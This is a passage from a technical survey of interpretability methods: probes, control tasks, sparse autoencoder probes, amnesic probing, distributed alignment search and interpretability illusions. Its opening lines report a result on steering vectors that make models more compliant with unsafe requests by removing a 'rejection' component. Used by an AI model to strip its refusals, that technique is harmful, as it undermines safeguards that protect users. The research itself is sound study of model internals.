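| Llama 3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four cases, the whole vector made the model no more compliant than it was without steering, so a prediction based on the label "unsafe" would have been wrong. Removing the rejection part had a large effect at Qwen's layer 13 and a smaller one at Llama's layer 15. At Llama's layer 23, the component was labeled as giving a broad overview that avoids the requested details, and removing it made almost no difference.

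## What does a sparse or linear probe show?

Researchers train a probe on examples they have sorted by concept, so its concept label is set before training. If a probe separates French text from other text almost perfectly, then someone with labeled examples can tell from the model's activations whether a text is French. This doesn't establish that the probe has found the model's representation of French, because the model may not use that information, or may use it in another form.

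A sparse probe seems to offer more, since it also picks out a small number k of neurons. Ordinary logistic regression can easily weight those neurons, but choosing them is hard because there are so many possible sets. One layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has 16,384 neurons, and so more than 700 billion possible sets of three.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe several ways to choose the k neurons that a sparse probe uses. The simplest is to rank neurons by how much their average activity differs between examples with and without the property, and keep the top k. Another is to train a probe on many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat until k are left. For small k, an exact optimization method can find the best set and prove that it is the best. With each method, the researchers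 then train a probe on only the chosen neurons and test it on new examples.

### How much did the probe learn by itself?

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any labeling of its inputs, even one unrelated to what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging with probes trained on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Each probe gave every word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb.

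The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb every time. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
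|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right.

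Selectivity has a flaw, though. The random tags depend only on the word, so accuracy on them also measures how easy it is to read the word off the activation, which is a property of the model. When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes the word itself easier to read.

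*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task doesn't resemble language, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best strategy is to memorize the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that got 74% of random tags right. It was the worst method tested by selectivity, but another comparison in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

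Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a count of bits. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags. If they share a probe that gives the right tag probability p, sending that tag costs −log₂ p bits, which is almost nothing when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the total is

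L = (bits to describe the probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation for word i and yᵢ is its tag. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary pairs takes a big probe, which is expensive to send.

An "online" version avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on them. Alice then uses the probe to send the next portion in fewer bits, and they repeat the process until all the tags are sent. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns from few examples.

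Using a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov needed 85 kilobits to encode the real tags and 470 to encode random ones. Code length was also more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's embeddings, which carry no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took more kilobits to encode (267 against 163). When they tried ten sizes and shapes of probe on the embeddings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the probes, and code length for none.

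Both methods date from when many probes were neural networks. Researchers now mostly use linear probes on language models, but these can overfit too. With 5,120 inputs, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labeling of 144 training examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that it has learned a real pattern. Even then, testing on new examples won't reveal that the probe relies on a shortcut if those examples contain the same shortcut.

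Current control tasks often target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Some work, such as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), still uses word-based random tags.

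The online code is closely related to a learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the number of training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes this way, with 2 to 1,024 examples.

### Why a large weight may have nothing to do with the concept

A probe can pass all these controls and still have weights that are easy to misread. The clearest example comes from brain recordings, in Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up the brain signal s that we care about plus the patient's heartbeat d, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

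x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best linear probe has weights w = (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. The second sensor contains no information about s, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first sensor's because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat. In another example from the same paper, the sensor with no signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal could therefore cut in the wrong place.

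Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, and contrast it with the pattern a, which describes how the data change when s changes. Here a = (1, 0), since raising s by one raises x₁ by one and leaves x₂ alone. For a single signal, one can get the pattern from the filter by multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

a ∝ Σw

If s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4, then Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), as expected.

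For steering, the difference matters a lot. Think of s as politeness and d as formality, with x₁ and x₂ as two coordinates of an activation:

| Vector added | Change in politeness (x₁ − x₂) | Change in formality (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The probe's weights raise politeness but also make the text less formal, while the pattern changes only politeness. So the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing it without side effects, even in a linear system with only two numbers.

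In a language model, the usual estimate of the pattern is the difference of means, Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The classic linear probe is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each of the two groups of examples. Applying Haufe's formula to this probe gives a multiple of Δμ. This probably helps explain why, in AxBench, the difference of means steered better than trained probes that detected concepts equally well.

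Sadeghi and Becker also tested the directions in between, using

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the classic probe, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They used truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

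In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same held for 59 of 60 combinations when the layer was varied, though the criterion allowed ties. It is less clear which direction steers best. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering were matched. All the probes were computed from the formula, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes trained by gradient descent.

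Haufe's example also applies to choosing neurons for a sparse probe. If x₁ and x₂ are neurons, ranking by mean difference leaves out x₂, because its average is the same whether s is high or low. Searching for the most accurate pair includes x₂, so the more accurate probe gives a more misleading list of neurons. This can't happen with k = 1, since a single neuron predicts a property only if its activity varies with that property.

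### What single neurons show

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A single neuron was nearly enough to detect some of these properties. They found a neuron that was active on French text and almost nothing else, and another that fired on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use the word.

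They then ablated such neurons. This hurt the models' predictions in the matching context and barely affected other text, which is good evidence that the models used them. But a neuron can reliably indicate French text even when the model barely depends on it. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

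Other single neurons looked just as good in the probe's test and turned out to do something else:

- **Compound words.** One neuron almost perfectly separated "prime factors" from other phrases containing "prime" or "factors". On ordinary text it also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, none of which were in the probe's dataset. Gurnee and colleagues think that early layers identify phrases through combinations of such neurons. For "social security", adding up three of them gave nearly perfect separation, although each one fired on many other things.
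- **Paper titles.** A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect). Yet titles made up less than half of the text on which it fired. The rest was section headings, which are so rare that a random sample of non-titles hardly contains any.
- **Athletes.** Neurons that picked out the names of players of one sport mostly fired on anything about that sport. The one for hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

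In each case, the probe's score was correct for its dataset, but the negative examples didn't include the inputs that would have revealed the mistake.

A poor result with one neuron is also ambiguous. The model may spread the property across many neurons that each represent several properties, or the property may be a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" doesn't need another neuron for living female soccer players, and a probe for that combination would do poorly with one neuron and well with three.

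Some properties don't seem to be sparse. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, their probes kept getting more accurate as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%. The researchers suspect that even the 1,024-neuron probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected ending, rather than falsehood.

### Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes?

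SAE features ought to suit sparse probing better than neurons do, because an SAE is meant to give each concept its own feature. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

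Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score will make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset and only then looked at its test score. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also didn't help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels.

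An earlier study by another group found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by using a weak baseline. When their SAE probes and baselines both read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised that to 19.6% against the same baselines. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

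Another possible advantage of SAE probes is that their inputs have labels a person can read. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to fire mostly on periods. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Someone who saw only the AUROC might have concluded that the model represents AI authorship. But the researchers also made this discovery with an ordinary probe, when they ran it on other text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. The labels could also be wrong, as with a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

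Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on changed data, using eight datasets in which, for example, they translated the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than plain logistic regression. The best-studied failure is a feature labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, which had an AUROC of 0.99 for the phrase "living room" in English text and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was more active on the English than on any translation, and it didn't fire on the French at all. The feature detects an English phrase, but the original test could not distinguish this from detecting the idea of a living room.

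A probe trained on one model can work quite well on another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map between two models' activations, then used the map to transfer a probe from one model to the other. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Steering directions transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

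### Removing what the probe finds

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make the model perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations by projection, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how much worse it performed.

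The model was BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The control was to remove the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT got 57–58% of the hidden words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 84.4 | 31.8 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
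| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 71.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

How well a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that property. The probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing by 26 points, but removing that property lowered BERT's performance by less than one point. The probe for named entities (names of people, places and so on) beat guessing by less than 5 points, but removing that property lowered performance by 9.

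Removing part of speech also caused the kind of errors we would expect. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". We would not expect the mistakes to be so specific to grammar if the projection had merely damaged the activations.

The method fails in the last row of the table. Removing all 41 kinds of grammatical relation left nothing of the activation, so removing random directions did exactly as much harm. Removing the 12 parts of speech meant deleting 240 of the 768 directions, which is a lot for testing one property.

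Haufe's example suggests one reason why it takes so many. Projecting the probe direction (1, −1) out of (s + d, d) gives (s/2 + d, s/2 + d), which still has half of s in each coordinate. A second probe will find it, and removing that probe's direction leaves nothing, so d is lost along with s. If we instead measure s with the filter and subtract it along the pattern, we get (s + d, d) − s·(1, 0) = (d, d), which removes s completely and keeps d. So a probe's weights can be the wrong direction to delete as well as the wrong direction to add.

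The projections also remove only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what remains. In a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word, the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, and probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also warn that the method may remove properties that correlate with the chosen one. To check for this, they gave BERT the correct tags back and retrained its output layer. For part of speech, BERT's accuracy rose to 66%, well above the original 57%. The tags and retraining therefore added more than the projection had removed, which makes the check hard to interpret.

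When removing a property does no harm, the model may still have used it. Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer, and they suggest that the model may have processed the boundaries earlier and no longer needed them there. Gurnee and colleagues similarly studied neurons that indicated a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time hardly affected the model's answers about those facts, either because the model had already computed the fact earlier or because other neurons carried the same information.

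## Does producing the expected output show that it is understood?

Activation patching allows a more specific test than amnesic probing because it replaces a property in an activation rather than deleting it. Researchers run the model on one input, the base, and overwrite all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input, the source. Suppose the base is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source is "The Colosseum is in". If overwriting the activation along one direction makes the model answer "Rome", that direction seems to represent which landmark the text is about, and the model seems to use it.

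Producing the expected output is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the intervention has to change the model's answer. But researchers often find the direction used in the intervention by training, and the training rewards that change. So a successful intervention may use something the model already does or add something new.

### Distributed alignment search

The standard way to train such a direction is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a guess about the algorithm the model follows. The guess implies a counterfactual answer, which is the answer the algorithm would give if one intermediate result came from the source input and everything else from the base input.

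Researchers then freeze the model and train a direction v of length one. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the patch is

h_b ← h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

The new activation matches the source along v and the base in every direction at right angles to v. Gradient descent adjusts v to make the counterfactual answer more probable, usually by minimizing −log p(counterfactual answer), the cross-entropy loss. For a concept that needs several dimensions, DAS trains a rotation of the whole activation and swaps k of the rotated coordinates. Researchers search for k by hand in the original method, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. The usual score is the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the counterfactual answer.

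A small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why it helps to learn the direction. The network computes "p and q" with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing p with the source's value should change the answer to "true". Copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", and someone who looked only at single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't store p separately. But the value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals p. Patching along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

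Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to take four items and judge whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. DAS found directions for "the first two match" and "the last two match" that gave the counterfactual answer 100% of the time.

### How a patch can create an effect

Suppose two inputs produce the activations A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0), and the model's output is the second coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second coordinate is zero for both inputs, so copying all of A into the run on B doesn't change the output.

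Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 only. The values of A and B along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v to B:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output rises from 0 to 1. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 instead gives (0, −1), and the output falls to −1. The two parts of the activation have opposite effects, so copying both leaves the output at 0. Each patch turns the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which the model never does by itself.

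Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They describe the first coordinate as causally disconnected and the second as dormant. If v points at an angle α from the disconnected direction towards the dormant one, the push along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. So training that rewards a larger effect tends to find an equal mix of the two.

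The patched activation (0, 1) is also one that neither input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. If a class of activations fills a disk of radius r around zero, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, 1.41r from its center. The paper reports similar shifts in language models for mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

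Grant and colleagues worry about shifts that activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and they don't conclude that the methods are invalid. An extra term in the training loss kept DAS's patched activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering its accuracy. Checking only the length of the patched activation wouldn't be enough to detect a shift, since (0, 1) has the same length as A and B.

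### A direction that did more than its whole layer

GPT-2 Small can complete "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how it does this kind of task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP, which sits between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute very little.

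Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
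|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the down matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average, and a negative fall means the preference for the right name increased.

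The MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, although copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened it. The MLP's down matrix compresses 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later in the model. The direction lost most of its effect when its component in those dimensions was removed. When the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights in the same place, it had an even larger effect than the original. This suggests that such a direction exists because of the MLP's position in the model, not because of anything the MLP learned.

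They trust the residual stream direction much more. It has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The earlier heads write to it, and removing the part that the later heads can't read leaves most of its effect intact. DAS found this direction in the same way as the misleading one, but the additional evidence about which components write and read each direction distinguishes the two.

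### Rank-one fact editing

The editing method ROME changes a model's answer about a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, by adding a rank-one update to one MLP's down matrix W, as a rank-one adapter on that matrix would. Makelov and colleagues recount a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits also work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. The same geometry helps explain this result, which is puzzling because one would expect the edits to work best in the layers that store the fact.

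Makelov and colleagues compared ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with an operation that subtracts (v·x)v from the neuron activation x. After the down matrix W, this adds −(v·x)Wv to the output. In layers 20 to 35, they could choose v so that the two had very similar effects. Adding to v any vector u for which Wu = 0 changes the read direction v but leaves the write direction Wv the same. The edit can therefore detect a subject such as the Eiffel Tower from neuron activity that doesn't affect the original model's output. When the researchers removed the part of v that W maps to zero, a success score with a maximum of 1 dropped below 0.001.

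They also proved the converse, that any one-dimensional patch to an MLP's neurons has a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token. So a working edit exists wherever there is a misleading patch.

Such an edit is fine as a way to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. Rank-one adapters on down matrices raise the same problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, the down matrix maps at least 22,528 of the 27,648 dimensions of its input to zero, and training can make an adapter's read direction use any of them.

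### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It begins with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns a number x into three neuron values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the one that carries x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory, though patching along either gives the same output.

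Wu and colleagues took the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), and removed the part that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the supposedly genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

That figure comes from using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally means rescaling it to length one first, as Makelov and colleagues' code does. Rescaling restores the output to 5, so the third neuron passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. The illusory direction also passes, because removing the ignored part and rescaling turns both directions into (0, 2, 1)/√5. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test can't separate genuine from illusory directions in the toy network, though not for the reason they give.

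Their more general argument is stronger. Inputs make activations vary along some directions, and later matrices discard some directions. There is no reason to expect the two sets of directions to be at right angles. A direction that faithfully represents a variable will therefore usually have a part that the next matrix discards, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the direction is misleading.

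They also criticize the experiments:

- **The MLP result is weak.** The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in preference can mean very little. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% and the answer stays the same.
- **The fact experiment invites overfitting.** Makelov and colleagues also trained a separate patch for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a patch may do no more than return the answer it trained on.

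The second criticism seems right. The first is less convincing, because several heads carry the position signal in this circuit, and a component can contribute a lot without flipping many answers on its own. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would flip the answer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals about name position that cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, because their argument predicts such a pair in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure" rather than an illusion. But a structure that has no net effect on ordinary inputs doesn't explain how the model answers them. For that question, copying the whole MLP is more informative than copying one trained direction.

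### Why a part can do more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned this comparison into a general method. They compare against whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a site. Because patching involves no training, it can transfer only what the model computed there. Shih and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a function vector worked far better than the model's own activation at the same layer.

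Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order, patching along a direction v of length one changes the score by

(g·v)(v·Δ)

The first factor is how strongly the output depends on v, and the second is how far the patch moves the activation along v. Adding up their product over a full set of perpendicular directions gives g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts add up to a negative number. In the example with A and B, g = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), so the two parts contribute 1 and −1, and the whole contributes 0.

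The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(|g||Δ| + g·Δ)

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between g and Δ. Its effect is larger than the whole-state effect g·Δ unless g and Δ point the same way. Over many pairs of inputs, the average effect of a direction v is vᵀMv, where M is the average of ½(gΔᵀ + Δgᵀ). The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest possible average effect, and the sum of all its eigenvalues is the average whole-state effect.

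A larger effect doesn't mean that training has isolated the concept more cleanly. Suppose the concept changes only the first coordinate, Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, g = (1, 1). Patching along the concept's own direction changes the output by 1, as does copying the whole state. Patching along the direction halfway between g and Δ changes it by 1.207, because this also moves the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

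Cross-entropy keeps falling as the counterfactual answer becomes more probable, even past the whole-state effect, so training with it pushes v towards the direction with the largest effect. Training with a squared-error loss that has a particular effect as its target should stop near that effect, and a difference of means is computed without using the size of the effect.

### Results across fourteen models

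Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last layer's output at the final token. The next-token scores depend only on this output, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as switching the whole input. They call this effect T and measure it in log odds.

When the DAS direction was trained with cross-entropy, its effect was above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. The researchers then trained again from the same starting directions, changing only the loss, which became the squared difference between the patch's effect and T. The effect then differed from T by a median of 3%.

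On tasks where every pair has the same two possible answers, the angle θ between g and the average Δ should predict the maximum effect before any training:

maximum / T = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3. The formula's median error ranged from 2.1% to 5.6% across the thirteen models that don't cap their output scores.

Whole-state patching could understate a concept's real effect, because it also copies other features that may happen to work against the concept. In six subject-verb agreement tasks, for example, the source changes the noun as well as its number ("senators" for "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number. The median effect per model was 1.20–2.14 times T, almost the same as the 1.17–2.09 for the original pairs, so the change of noun doesn't explain the excess.

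Whole-state patching at a single site inside the network usually transfers only part of T. In six smaller models, the researchers compared whole-state patching with DAS at 18,221 sites, each a region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small (median 0.04 T).

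Much of the excess inside the network came from attention. A trained direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position, even where copying the whole state doesn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, DAS lost 58% of its total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The result again depended on the loss. Interventions trained with a squared-error loss toward T still had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites. When the same loss instead targeted the site's own whole-state effect, the trained interventions ended up close to that effect. The difference of means, which requires no training, was also close to it.

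### CausalGym's scores

Inflated effects can change which method looks best. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, uses 29 language tasks to compare methods for locating concepts, ranking them by how strongly their patches change the output. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the tasks. After they fixed this, differences of means and probes scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored highest on all 19, in all five model sizes they reran.

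They then checked whether DAS was ahead because it had found better sites in the model, and found that it had not. At the sites where DAS scored best, whole-state patching scored about as well as it did at its own best sites, so nearly all of the lead was excess. CausalGym had also reported scores with a control task subtracted, similar to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. On those scores, DAS beat whole-state patching on the typical task only in the two smallest of nine models.

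The comparison doesn't overturn every published result. CausalGym traces how one model handles words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, through the sites where whole-state patching also has its largest effects. Another paper reported a sentiment direction with 109.8% of the effect of switching the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz's rerun gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0–137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of the whole state.

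### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a trained direction's effect compare it with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever setting gives the site the larger effect.
2. Report the trained effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. If it is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
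3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero but the trained effect is, don't take the trained effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the trained patch with attention frozen. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a movie review. The source replaces positive words in the review, such as "sweet" and "cherished", with negative ones. Effects are multiples of T.

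| Site | Trained direction | Whole state | Ratio | Trained direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |
| Last layer, final token | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching suggests that "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, whereas the trained effects alone would suggest the reverse.

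The check takes little compute, at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no gradients. But it measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction represents the concept. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. Their well-supported residual stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so part of its effect would count as excess.

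The whole-state effect can also be too low a reference if the model spreads a concept across three or more regions of the text. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only base models, before instruction tuning, and only patches that swap values between two inputs. Their numbers don't apply directly to steering vectors or adapters, which add something without copying it from another run.

### If the map can be anything

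DAS allows only rotations of the activation, but the theory behind it, causal abstraction, permits any invertible map φ. One transforms the activation with φ, swaps some of the resulting numbers between two inputs, and transforms back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. Their proof makes four other assumptions:

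- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map φ can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because φ produces the match, we learn nothing about the network from it.

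Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models on the name-completion task to an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. When they used a neural network as φ, they got the counterfactual answer essentially 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

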